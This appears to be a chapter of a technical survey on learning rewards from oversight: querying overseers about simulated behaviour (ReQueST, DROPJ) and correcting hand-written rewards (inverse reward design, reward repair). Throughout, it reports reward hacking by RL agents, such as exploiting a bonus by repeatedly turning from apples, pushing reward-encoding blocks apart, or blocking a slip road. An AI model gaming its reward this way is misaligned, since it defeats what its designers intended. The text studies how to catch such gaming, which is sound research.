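The reward model is an ensemble of four neural networks, each of which estimates the probabilities of the three labels. Each label has a fixed reward. In one task the rewards were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, so a step that is 60% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe has a predicted reward of 0.6 − 1, or −0.4.

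For a trajectory $\tau$ with states $s_0,\dots,s_T$ and actions $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$, the generative model gives a probability

$$p(\tau)\;\propto\;p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

and the search looks for

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\;J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

Here $J$ measures how well a clip meets the objective. The second term, a realism penalty, lowers the score of improbable clips, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

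Suppose the household robot's simulator can generate two clips. In one, the robot starts beside a lit stove, a scene with probability one in 10,000, and walks away. In the other, a pan floats above the flame, which has probability one in a trillion. The floating pan scores 8 on the objective and the abandoned stove scores 3. With $\lambda=0$, the search picks the floating pan. The logarithms of the two probabilities are −27.6 for the floating pan and −9.2 for the abandoned stove, so the search picks the abandoned stove for any $\lambda$ above about 0.27.

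The probability covers the starting scene and the consequences of each action, but not the choice of action. Choosing to walk away from the stove therefore adds no penalty, even if no policy so far would do it. This freedom to choose any action is the main difference from on-policy queries. But the penalties for rare and impossible scenes differ only in size, so a strong penalty also steers the search away from rare scenes that do occur.

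### The errors that each objective can find

The ideal query would be the one whose answer most improves the agent's performance after deployment. Reddy and colleagues can't compute this, because they don't assume that the designers know the deployment environment, so they use four substitutes:

| Objective | What the search looks for | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | Steps on which the networks disagree | Rewards that the labels so far leave undetermined |
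| Highest predicted reward | The best behaviour according to the reward model | Overrated behaviour |
| Lowest predicted reward | The worst behaviour according to the reward model | Underrated behaviour, and poor knowledge of danger |
| Most novel | Steps far from all labelled ones | Errors that all the networks share |

The measure of uncertainty is the average KL divergence between each network's prediction and the mean prediction. If two networks give a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%, with the remaining probability on neutral, the measure is 0.37. If all four give it 50%, the measure is zero, although the mean prediction is 50% in both cases. The search therefore favours steps on which the networks disagree and passes over steps for which they all make the same uncertain prediction.

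The highest-reward clip can expose reward hacking before deployment. The search that produces it looks in the simulator for behaviour that the reward model scores highly, as training would otherwise do in the real environment. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, the search is likely to find it, and the overseer sees it before any robot has learned it.

This objective also works where the networks agree. If all four have learned to reward switching off appliances at midnight, disagreement won't lead the search to the freezer, but a high predicted reward can. However, the simulator must be able to show a freezer, and each round yields only one such clip, so a worse error elsewhere can delay finding this one.

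Failures to penalise are harder to find. If every network confidently labels the unattended flame neutral, searching for uncertain predictions or for the highest and lowest predicted rewards will miss it. Only the search for novelty can then find the flame, and that search may return other unfamiliar scenes instead.

### Digits, a map and a racing car

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three settings, with three random seeds for each result. The overseers were programs that knew the true labels. In the two settings with movement, the training data also included a small set of labelled, imperfect demonstrations.

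One of those tasks was a square map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner during testing, where the trap lay between it and the goal. ReQueST's reward model learned to detect every unsafe state in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which used labels only for real behaviour in the training environment, detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. One generated that behaviour by following a policy that maximised the current learned reward, as Christiano and colleagues did, and the other by moving the agent at random.

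On the map, the highest-reward queries also exposed an example of reward hacking. The demonstrations went up and to the right from the starting corner to the goal, and the early reward model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The first highest-reward queries therefore appeared in the far corner, beyond the goal. The overseer labelled them neutral, and later queries moved into the goal.

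This was an easy test for hypothetical queries, however. Reddy and colleagues supplied the rule of movement by hand, and the search could place the agent anywhere on the map in a single step with no realism penalty, so a query was in effect a point on the map. The real agent could also have reached the trap, since crossing the whole map diagonally takes about 142 steps and an episode had 1,000. Neither rival method explored deliberately, so the result doesn't show that imagining the trap works better than exploring to find it.

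Another comparison separates the benefit of the simulator from that of the four objectives. When the overseer labelled points chosen at random from the whole map, the reward model still learned, but more slowly. Much of the advantage on the map therefore came from being able to ask about any place. The objectives made a larger difference in a top-down racing game, where ReQueST clearly outperformed asking about random clips from the simulator.

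Reddy and colleagues also removed one objective at a time. On the map, only removing the uncertainty objective hurt results. The highest-reward queries had exposed an error there, but the other three objectives were enough without them. In the racing game, removing the lowest-reward objective hurt most, because without it the car seldom left the road and the overseer saw few unsafe states. For handwritten digits, searching for novelty helped at first but later wasted questions on similar-looking images.

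The best strength for the realism penalty differed by task:

| Task | What changed between training and testing | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Labelled digits 5 to 9 in training, digits 0 to 4 in testing | An intermediate penalty |
| Map | The starting corner | No penalty |
| Racing game | Nothing | Every next state must follow from the simulator |

Unrealistic queries helped when the test conditions differed sharply from training. Reddy and colleagues designed the map to create this difference, and they tried only the two extreme settings there. In the racing game, clips were incomprehensible even with a strong penalty, so they started each clip from a real image and used the simulator to generate the rest. Their search could exploit errors in the simulator, much as a policy exploits errors in a reward model.

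Asking about imagined behaviour also has a drawback when the agent is tested under the training conditions. In those tests, ReQueST did about as well as the methods that used real behaviour, or worse, on the digit and map tasks. Questions about states far from those the agent visits use up answers that could have improved the reward model where the agent goes.

### Real people in a three-dimensional arena

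The 2019 experiments left open whether people could judge clips from a simulator that had to learn a complicated scene. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested this with contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent saw an arena from its own point of view and had to eat apples by moving close to them. Two apples lay in the open, and a third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge was unsafe.

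Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena and recorded about 15,000 episodes. They were told to visit as many places and try as many movements as they could without falling. Rahtz and colleagues trained the simulator on these recordings. Contractors then watched imagined clips and drew reward sketches, which are curves that give a reward between −1 and 1 for every moment of a clip. The sketching took eight hours for 500 clips of random behaviour and two hours for 200 more clips that a search had composed for high or low predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues didn't use the uncertainty and novelty objectives.

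The resulting agent ate about two of the three apples. A random agent ate about one and fell off the edge in roughly half of its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm given the true reward learned to eat all three, but fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. ReQueST's training had 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on arena size, and all of them were mistakes by the contractors while exploring.

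Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new simulator and collected new sketches. The agent's safety in testing did not change significantly. The contractors had given low rewards whenever the agent came too close to the edge, and this was enough to keep it away.

That explanation also limits the result to settings where some states are visibly close to unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where opening the gripper turns a safe state into an unsafe one almost at once. Designers could record a robot dropping plastic cups and hope that the simulator generalizes to porcelain ones.

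In a second version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks encoded the reward sent to the standard algorithm. That algorithm learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and ate hardly any apples. The ReQueST agent planned using the learned reward instead, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. It was the only agent that could do the task. It still sometimes touched the blocks, especially in the smallest arena, where they were hard to avoid.

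The reward model scored one image at a time, so it could not detect when the agent ate an apple. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a handwritten bonus of 100 points for a sudden drop from a high predicted reward, which should happen when a nearby apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, then turning back to do it again. The search for high-reward clips was not directed towards this behaviour because it had maximised only the learned part of the reward. A search meant to catch reward hacking in advance must use the same reward that the deployed agent will pursue.

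Imagined clips don't by themselves solve the problem of rare events. In a comparison with simpler labels, contractors marked only eating an apple as good, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success.

### A person playing inside the simulator

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, replaced the search with a person. Their method, DROPJ, trains a world model (a learned simulator) from recorded behaviour. Someone then plays the game inside it, exploring freely and visiting unsafe states on purpose. A program cuts pairs of short clips from this play, and the overseer compares them.

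For each pair, the overseer says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically. If both are, the overseer says which is better. The answer becomes a target $\mu$ for the predicted probability $P$ that the first clip wins, and training reduces the penalty

$$-\mu\log P-(1-\mu)\log(1-P)$$

The target $\mu$ is 1 when the first clip wins for safety and 0.75 when it wins for another reason, such as speed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the penalty for a target of 0.75 is lowest when the total rewards differ by $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points. For a target of 1, a larger difference always lowers the penalty. The reward model therefore learns to separate safe clips from unsafe ones more strongly than fast clips from slow ones. But this version counts two unsafe clips as equal, so the answers don't distinguish a wheel on the grass from a car deep in the field. A version for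 roads with potholes and other cars gives each hazard its own weight and uses the weight of the most serious hazard in the pair.

The main difference from ReQueST is that the clips are made before the reward model. In the racing game, playing took five minutes, for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each. On the computer that Kazantzidis and colleagues used, ReQueST's search took more than three minutes for each 50-step clip. The ReQueST model with the best balance of reward and safety used 75 clips, so its overseer would have waited about four hours for them.

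To isolate the effect of the person's play, they also trained a reward on it using ReQueST's three labels. The average return was higher than ReQueST's, though the evidence was weak ($p=0.06$ in ten test episodes). The person's clips were also more diverse, scoring 25.6 against 14.4. Adding safety questions to preferences reduced the time the car spent on grass, but the car drove more cautiously and earned less than the best preference-trained car.

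However, people also fail to imagine some states. ReQueST's clips included a few kinds of state that the person's play had missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these are probably rare situations that the agent need not prioritise. This may be right for average performance in a racing game, but the lit stove is also rare, and an overseer who never thought of it while playing will not be asked about it afterwards.

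DROPJ also does not look for behaviour that the finished reward model overrates. The person plays once, and the program draws the pairs at random from that play, so reward hacking can stay hidden until deployment. Kazantzidis and colleagues propose training first on a person's play and then running a few rounds of ReQueST's search, which would restore the highest-reward query.

### What the simulator must already contain

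With ReQueST, the overseer answers fewer questions about real behaviour, but the method needs a simulator that can produce the right states. In the digit experiment, the overseer labelled only digits 5 to 9 in the methods that used real images. ReQueST could also generate images of 0 to 4, the test digits, because Reddy and colleagues had trained its generative model on all ten digits.

The result is still useful, because unlabelled recordings are often much easier to get than an overseer's answers, and the experiment shows how a simulator can use them. The equivalent for the household robot would be to train the simulator on thousands of unlabelled videos of homes, some with fish tanks, and then compose a clip in which the robot switches off a pump. If none of the videos showed a fish tank, the simulator would have no basis for composing that clip.

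The three kinds of unqueried state therefore require different recordings. If 50,000 recorded evenings include five with a lit stove, the simulator has some examples to learn from, and the search can turn them into many different questions. The robot can't record the inside of the workshop, but a person with the key can, just as Rahtz's contractors went to places that an untrained agent would seldom have reached. Recordings of the fish tank must come from another house.

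In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace and Schölkopf (2024) analyse an algorithm that learns an environment model from a fixed set of recordings and asks for preferences over simulated behaviour. The algorithm is optimistic about uncertain rewards, to find informative questions, and pessimistic where the recordings don't support the simulator. Its theoretical guarantee shows the same dependence, because it rests on how well the recordings of the environment, rather than the overseer's answers, cover the best policy.

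Training makes this requirement harder to meet. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on states a changed policy visits, and its errors compound along that policy's trajectories. One system in the survey, World-VLA-Loop, updates its simulator with recordings of the latest policy. But someone has to run that policy to record it, which brings back the real visits that imagined behaviour was meant to avoid.

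Simulators have improved greatly since the arena experiment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which works entirely inside a video world model to improve a policy beyond the behaviour in its recordings. This is good evidence that a simulator can support planning in a complicated world. But Dreamer 4's reward model learns from the recorded data, so the result does not test whether imagined clips can correct a reward.

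A simpler alternative is to choose questions from the recordings themselves, as *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) does. This approach needs no simulator and shows the overseer only things that happened, but it can't compose a new situation from familiar parts. In the paper's experiments, a trivial reward function was enough to produce a good policy on many standard tasks for learning from recordings. A good policy on such a task is therefore poor evidence that any method, including asking about imagined clips, has learned the right reward.

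### Pictures for which no true reward exists

Even a simulator trained on broad recordings makes mistakes, and some of the images it generates could never occur in the real environment. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates the problem with a small video game. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired and earns 10 points for hitting a target, or 20 for hitting its centre. A target explodes when hit, and the shape of the explosion shows how many points the hit was worth.

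The simulator in his example predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. The patch is too small to show that a bullet is about to hit, so the simulator draws a malformed explosion. No real game contains that picture, so a reward function can give it any value and still be correct in every real state. More real data therefore can't determine that value.

The reward value chosen for an imagined state can decide whether planning works. Talvitie wrote a reward function for the game that checked for the correct explosions and was right about every real state. These explosions seldom appeared in the flawed simulator, so hits earned nothing in the plan while firing each bullet still lost a point, and planning failed. Talvitie also trained a reward model on the simulator's own pictures, pairing each with the reward that the same actions had earned in the real game. With this model,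 planning worked about as well as it did with a perfect simulator, provided that the flawed simulator had also been trained on its own predictions.

He explains this with a bound on the error in the predicted return. Let $s_t$ be the real state after a sequence of actions, and $z_t$ the simulator's state after the same sequence. If the environment is deterministic and the actions don't depend on what the agent sees, the average error over $T$ steps is at most

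$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|\Big]$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one. The simulator's picture doesn't have to look right for this to be small. The learned reward for the picture only has to match the true reward for what would really have happened.

An overseer who sees only the picture can't supply that label reliably. For example, the simulator in the arena experiment sometimes made apples shimmer in and out of view, and Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to treat a partly visible apple as absent if they weren't sure. By Talvitie's standard, the right answer depends on whether the apple would be there in the real arena. Running the same actions in the real environment would settle it, but that would mean visiting the state the simulator was meant to let people avoid.

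Blurred clips raise a similar problem. Contractors were told to draw a reward of 0 when a clip became too distorted to understand. This is a reasonable way to keep people working, but it treats their uncertainty as evidence that the state is neutral. If dangerous scenes were blurred more often than ordinary ones, the reward model would learn to treat danger as harmless. Rahtz and colleagues believe that poor simulator quality was the main cause of the reward model's mistakes. They also chose the model's settings by trying agents in the real arena, because its error on held-back sketches predicted performance poorly. They acknowledge that developers of a real robot could not do this.

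Kazantzidis and colleagues let people skip such clips instead. Two people independently went through 600 questions about the racing game, and both skipped 172 of them (29%), partly because the simulator had garbled objects or scenery. When both answered and at least one clip was unsafe, they disagreed only about 2% of the time. Skipping avoids false labels but leaves those states unlabelled, and more complicated roads led to more garbled clips and more skipped questions.

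The simulated overseers used in 2019 avoided these difficulties on the map because every point there had a true label. Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that the racing game's own reward doesn't apply to states the simulator invents, so it can't replace a person's answers about them. Experiments with simulated overseers may therefore overstate how informative imagined clips are.

### Hypothetical queries for language-model agents

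Chatbot developers already ask people about responses that no user has received. Those responses still come from a real policy answering a real prompt, so asking about them is an ordinary query about the policy's behaviour. For a language-model agent that runs commands or sends messages, a hypothetical query would also need a simulated environment. If the agent managed a company's files, for example, a simulator would write the contents of a folder, a sequence of commands and the computer's reply to each one. The overseer would judge the transcript, and no real file would change.

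Following ReQueST, a search would then look for transcripts that the reward model scores unusually high or low, or on which several reward models disagree. These transcripts could include commands that the current agent would never issue. Text comes in separate tokens, so the search couldn't adjust it smoothly as it adjusts an image, but Reddy and colleagues note that one can use other search methods in such cases. The simplest would generate many transcripts and keep the best one for each objective.

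Longer texts are less probable, so the realism penalty would make the search favour short incidents unless the designers divided the log-probability by the number of tokens. If the log-probability averages −0.7 per token, 100 tokens of simulated replies total −70 and 500 tokens total −350. With $\lambda=0.1$, the longer transcript would lose 28 points more for its length alone.

Simulated text could also mislead an overseer more easily than a blurred video could. Suppose the agent deletes a folder and the simulator writes that a backup exists, when a real company would have none. The transcript would be clear and plausible, so the overseer would have no reason to skip it and would approve the deletion as harmless. The reward model would then learn that deleting such folders is acceptable.

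The experiments with ReQueST, its three-dimensional successor and DROPJ used digits, a map, driving games and an arena. None involved a language-model agent, so they don't show whether the full method would work for one. A fair test could compose transcripts in this way, collect an overseer's labels, and then run the same commands in a sealed copy of a real computer system. Comparing the results with the simulated outcomes would show how often the overseer approved commands that were harmless only in the simulator.

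## Putting edge cases to designers and repairing written rewards

Most of the methods so far learn a reward from the overseer's answers alone. Many developers instead start from a reward written by hand, such as a formula for the average speed of traffic. The formula usually works in the situations its author had in mind but may be badly wrong in others. Questions to the overseer, who is often the author, then serve only to find and correct the formula's mistakes.

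### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. The designer chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those environments but weak evidence of what they want in others.

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the author writes, $w^{*}$ the true weights and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The model assumes that the author is more likely to write weights that lead to a high true return there:

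$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory of a robot that optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the trajectory's features. A larger $\beta$ means a more careful author. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward.

Suppose a designer writes a reward that gives a household robot 1 point for each appliance it switches off at night, and the training house has five appliances, including a television. There are two candidates for the true reward. The first is the formula as written. The second gives 1 point for each appliance except the television and takes away 10 points if the robot switches the television off. The only other formula the designer could have written would make the robot switch off everything but the television. If the first candidate is right,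 the robot earns 5 points by following the written formula and 4 by following the alternative. If the second is right, it earns −6 and 4. With $\beta=0.5$, the designer would choose the written formula 62% of the time in the first case and 0.7% in the second. If both candidates were equally likely beforehand, the designer's choice of the written formula lowers the probability of the second from 50% to about 1%.

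If the penalty were for switching off a fish tank instead of the television, it wouldn't change the value of any behaviour in the training house, which has no fish tank. The designer would therefore be equally likely to write the formula whether or not the fish matter. The missing penalty would be no evidence that the designer doesn't mind, so the probability that the fish matter would stay at 50%.

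Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through the lava. Their robot sampled many weights consistent with the written reward and planned for the worst of them, so it mostly avoided lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of such planning as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

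The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings in training but different ones for lava, which one sensor classed as grass and the other as target. However the reward weight was split between the sensors, the robot would have behaved the same way in training, so it headed for a target that both sensors classed as target. The method did worse when the reward was based on the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could label lava as target before the reward was applied. The household robot would have the same problem if its vision system labelled a fish tank as a forgotten appliance.

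Planning for the worst case is a form of pessimism and has the same drawback. The robot avoids lava, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected that the key to doing better would be asking the designer follow-up questions.

### Choosing among candidate rewards

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, ask the designer to choose among rewards that a program has selected. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. With some details filled in, the training environment offers three flights:

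| Price | Layover | Overnight leg | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| $7 | No | Yes | 10 |
| $8 | Yes | No | 13 |

Alice first penalises only the price, and the program buys the $6 flight. She adds a penalty of 5 for layovers, the program buys the $7 flight, and she stops there. She has forgotten overnight legs, but nothing in the training environment reveals this. If the program later has to choose between a direct overnight flight for $6 and a direct daytime flight for $8, it will buy the overnight one, even though its total penalty for Alice is 9 and the daytime flight's is 8.

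Inverse reward design learns from her final formula only that the $7 flight is best. To learn more, the program can offer her two rewards that ignore layovers. One penalises only the price and selects the $6 flight, while the other also penalises overnight legs and selects the $8 flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she prefers the $8 one. Both flights have a layover, so she must be willing to pay more than $2 to avoid a night in the air.

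The program chooses the set of rewards whose answer should tell it most about the true reward $r^{*}$:

$$\text{gain}=H[\text{answer}]-\mathbb{E}_{r^{*}}\Big[H[\text{answer}\mid r^{*}]\Big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose Alice is equally likely to value avoiding an overnight leg at $0 or $3, and makes no mistakes. The program can't predict whether she will choose the $6 or the $8 flight, so the first term is 1 bit. Her true reward would determine her choice exactly, so the second term is zero and the gain is 1 bit. If the two rewards led to equally good flights, she would be equally likely to choose either one, whatever her true reward. Both terms would be 1 bit and the gain would be zero. A rule that picked the question with the most unpredictable answer would rate the two questions equally.

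Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers, using flight shopping and a 10-by-10 grid with objects to approach or avoid. They asked 20 questions per experiment and measured regret in 100 unseen environments. The program learned more from large sets of candidate rewards at first, because the designer's choices quickly identified the best behaviour in training. After as few as five questions, small sets did better than letting the designer choose from all 10,000 rewards in that experiment, because the designer had to compare imperfect behaviours. Choosing small sets by expected gain worked substantially better than choosing them at random.

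In another experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features. The program could infer this reward from the answers even though the questions still offered only simple weighted sums. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a simple weighted sum, it had high regret in the test environments but became confident in its estimate, which would give it little reason to ask another question.

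The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. If none of Alice's training flights had an overnight leg, no two rewards could lead to flights that differed in whether they had one. Mindermann and colleagues suggest choosing the training environments as well.

### Choosing the environment

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, do this. Designers normally write a reward for a few environments, find one where it fails, and revise it, often after deployment. Assisted reward design tries to bring those discoveries forward:

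1. The designer writes a reward that works in the current set of environments.
2. The program uses inverse reward design to work out which true rewards remain plausible.
3. It draws candidate environments at random from a large collection, and estimates how much a new design for each would narrow down the true reward.
4. It shows the designer the most informative one, together with the behaviour that the current reward produces there.
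5. The designer revises the reward, and the program repeats the process.

The rule in step 3 is again expected information gain. For a candidate environment $M$ it is

$$f(M)=H[w\mid D]-\mathbb{E}\Big[H[w\mid D,\tilde w_M]\Big]$$

where $D$ is the record of earlier designs and $\tilde w_M$ the designer's answer to $M$. The rule doesn't look for failures. He and Dragan found that the environments it chose nevertheless tended to be ones where the current reward failed.

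The robot vacuum cleaner example suggests why. If "remove dirt" and "remove objects" are equally plausible, a living room with only crumbs on the floor gives no information about which is right, because the robot should do the same thing under both. A home study with a jigsaw puzzle on the floor gives 1 bit. The robot's behaviour there has a 50% chance of being wrong, whichever of the two rewards it currently follows. An environment that separates plausible rewards is therefore also likely to expose a mistake in the current one.

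He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car merging into the left lane of a three-lane motorway, with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. Designers could in principle have checked about 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones. He and Dragan compared the method with choosing arrangements at random and with choosing the most "difficult" ones, scored by the sum of the inverse distances to each car and cone.

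With simulated designers, the information rule reduced regret in the deployment environments faster than both alternatives. Some of its most useful environments had low difficulty scores. In one, there were just two other cars on the road, but the current reward made the car crash. The difficulty rule kept proposing crowded, rather similar scenes. He and Dragan suggest that these seldom caused failures because earlier designs had already dealt with such difficulties. Crowding is therefore a poor guide to whether the reward is wrong in a scene.

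They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true reward, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as those against collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards from the information rule led to the fewest violations on average.

Some companies use the violation count itself to choose environments, but this can find only the kinds of failure that somebody has already listed. Several of the scenes that experts rated as the worst failures broke none of the seven rules, including some in which the car narrowly missed another car. A person watching the scene can object to such failures even if nobody has written a rule against them.

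The deployment environments in these tests used the same kinds of cars and cones, with the cars restricted to a narrower range of positions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find revealing cases within a collection, but it did not test novel states. He and Dragan warn that the robot could still fail in unanticipated ways if deployment differs drastically from the collection.

### Correcting a reward instead of replacing it

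A designer using these methods has to write or choose rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask only for comparisons of behaviour, as ordinary RLHF does, but use the answers to correct a written reward. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), represents the reward as

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

where $g$ is a neural network that starts at zero. Any true reward can be written in this form. The approach should save answers if the written reward is mostly right, because $g$ then has to learn only a few corrections.

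In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, which might be an existing controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations. The overseer compares trajectories from the two policies, and the method refits $g$ to all the answers so far.

The answers usually leave a choice about what to correct. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can clean one room each evening:

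| Room | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Study, with the jigsaw | 10 | −5 |
| Living room | 8 | 6 |
| Kitchen | 5 | 9 |
| Hall | 3 | 3 |

The trained policy cleans the study, but the overseer prefers the reference policy, which cleans the hall. The Bradley-Terry model gives this preference a probability of 88% if the hall scores 2 points more than the study. The correction could create this gap by raising the hall from 3 to 12 or by lowering the study from 10 to 1. If it raises the hall, the next policy cleans the hall like the reference policy, so comparing them reveals nothing new. If it lowers the study, the next policy tries the living room, which is an improvement.

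PBRR favours lowering the study. Let $D^{+}$ be the set of comparisons in which the written reward already agrees with the overseer, and $D^{-}$ the set in which it doesn't. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{D^{+}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{D^{-}}g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a trajectory. The first term is the usual penalty for mispredicting the overseer. The next discourages any change where the written reward ranks the pair correctly. The last discourages changes to the preferred trajectory when the ranking is wrong, so most of the correction has to come from lowering the other one. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as agreeing comparisons accumulate, which lets later answers correct other kinds of error.

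This design suits written rewards that are too optimistic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve such rewards. They also prove that the design can save many questions. In a choice among $n$ options like the first three rounds of a tournament, only a pair that includes the overrated option helps, and comparing options at random takes $n/2$ questions on average to find one. With 1,000 options, that is 500 questions, while PBRR needs one.

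 The proof assumes that the written reward overrates one option and ranks the truly best option above all the others.

That assumption doesn't hold in the table, because the kitchen is the best room and the written reward underrates it. After the first correction, the robot cleans the living room, and the overseer prefers this to the hall. The written reward also ranks the living room above the hall, so the method changes nothing and the robot never tries the kitchen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example in which repair stops at a policy that beats the reference policy but isn't the best.

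### Wider exploration and its guarantee

The full algorithm has a fallback for such cases. It keeps a set of policies that could still be the best, given the answers so far, and measures the difference between each pair in the same way as REGIME. The overseer compares the trained policy with the reference policy if both are in the set and their difference is large enough relative to the largest difference between any pair. Otherwise, the overseer compares the pair with the largest difference. A constant $C_1$ sets the threshold. With $C_1=2$, the difference between the trained and reference policies must be more than half the largest difference. In the example, this would eventually show the overseer the kitchen.

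With this fallback, total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $C_1\sqrt T$. The proof assumes that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features, that the overseer follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that the weights and features have known bounds. A version for unknown environments also requires finitely many states and actions. The regret bound matches that of an earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues up to constants, so it doesn't prove that starting from a written reward reduces the number of answers needed from the overseer.

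Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the theorem in three tiny worlds, each with six states and 729 possible policies. Regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt T$, as predicted. But they had to use a much smaller margin of uncertainty than the theorem requires, because the theoretical margin would not have ruled out any policies in a feasible number of rounds.

Their main experiments switch the fallback off because nobody can compute the set of possibly best policies for a neural network, so the regret bound doesn't apply to them. A weaker theorem covers the algorithm without the fallback. It guarantees that if the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The trained policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so that reward ranks each of its trajectories at least as high as any from the reference policy. The overseer has compared all these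 pairs, and the repaired reward agrees with every answer, so the true ranking must be the same.

This theorem assumes that the overseer's answers contain no mistakes and are based on how far each trajectory falls short of the best possible behaviour. The simulated overseer in the experiments instead compared total rewards and made random errors. The guarantee of doing no worse than the reference policy is also weak if that policy is poor.

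### Results on four flawed rewards

The experiments used four tasks, most of which come from the benchmark of Pan and colleagues. The number of comparisons per round differed widely:

| Task | What the written reward leads to | Comparisons per round | Total after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 | 722 |
| Traffic | Blocking a slip road so that motorway traffic flows | 361 | 722 |
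| Blood glucose | Cheap treatment at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, PBRR had a substantially higher true return than every other method in three of the tasks. In traffic, it matched RLHF that learned a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later repeated the main comparison with nine random seeds. In every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each other method in at least one round, and no other method was significantly better than PBRR after the first answers.

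The tomato task shows how the rival methods failed. RLHF from scratch was trained on many comparisons in which the overseer preferred the trajectory that visited more tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, it had learned to reward standing on a tomato square, so the robot stayed at one tomato, even though the true reward counts only the first visit to each. Another rival method also learned a correction, but it compared only trajectories from its own policy, which headed for the sprinkler. The overseer preferred those that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for that route, and the robot never went to the other half of the grid.

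Comparisons with a reference policy provided a contrast that the trained policy alone could not. When half of PBRR's questions instead compared two trajectories of the trained policy, early results were worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, although the pandemic policy eventually did better. The reference policy didn't have to be good, since using a randomly initialised one left the results largely unchanged, presumably because it still behaved differently from the trained policy.

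PBRR needed the written reward to contain some information. When a random neural network replaced it in the tomato task, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance. PBRR still worked with rewards that were too pessimistic, including one that penalised three of the nine tomatoes, but it needed more comparisons.

### Training for longer than the repair did

In the relearning test of the repaired rewards, new policies did nearly as well as possible when they trained for as long as the policies used during repair. Longer training barely changed traffic performance and improved the pandemic policy, but it eventually worsened the glucose patient's outcomes.

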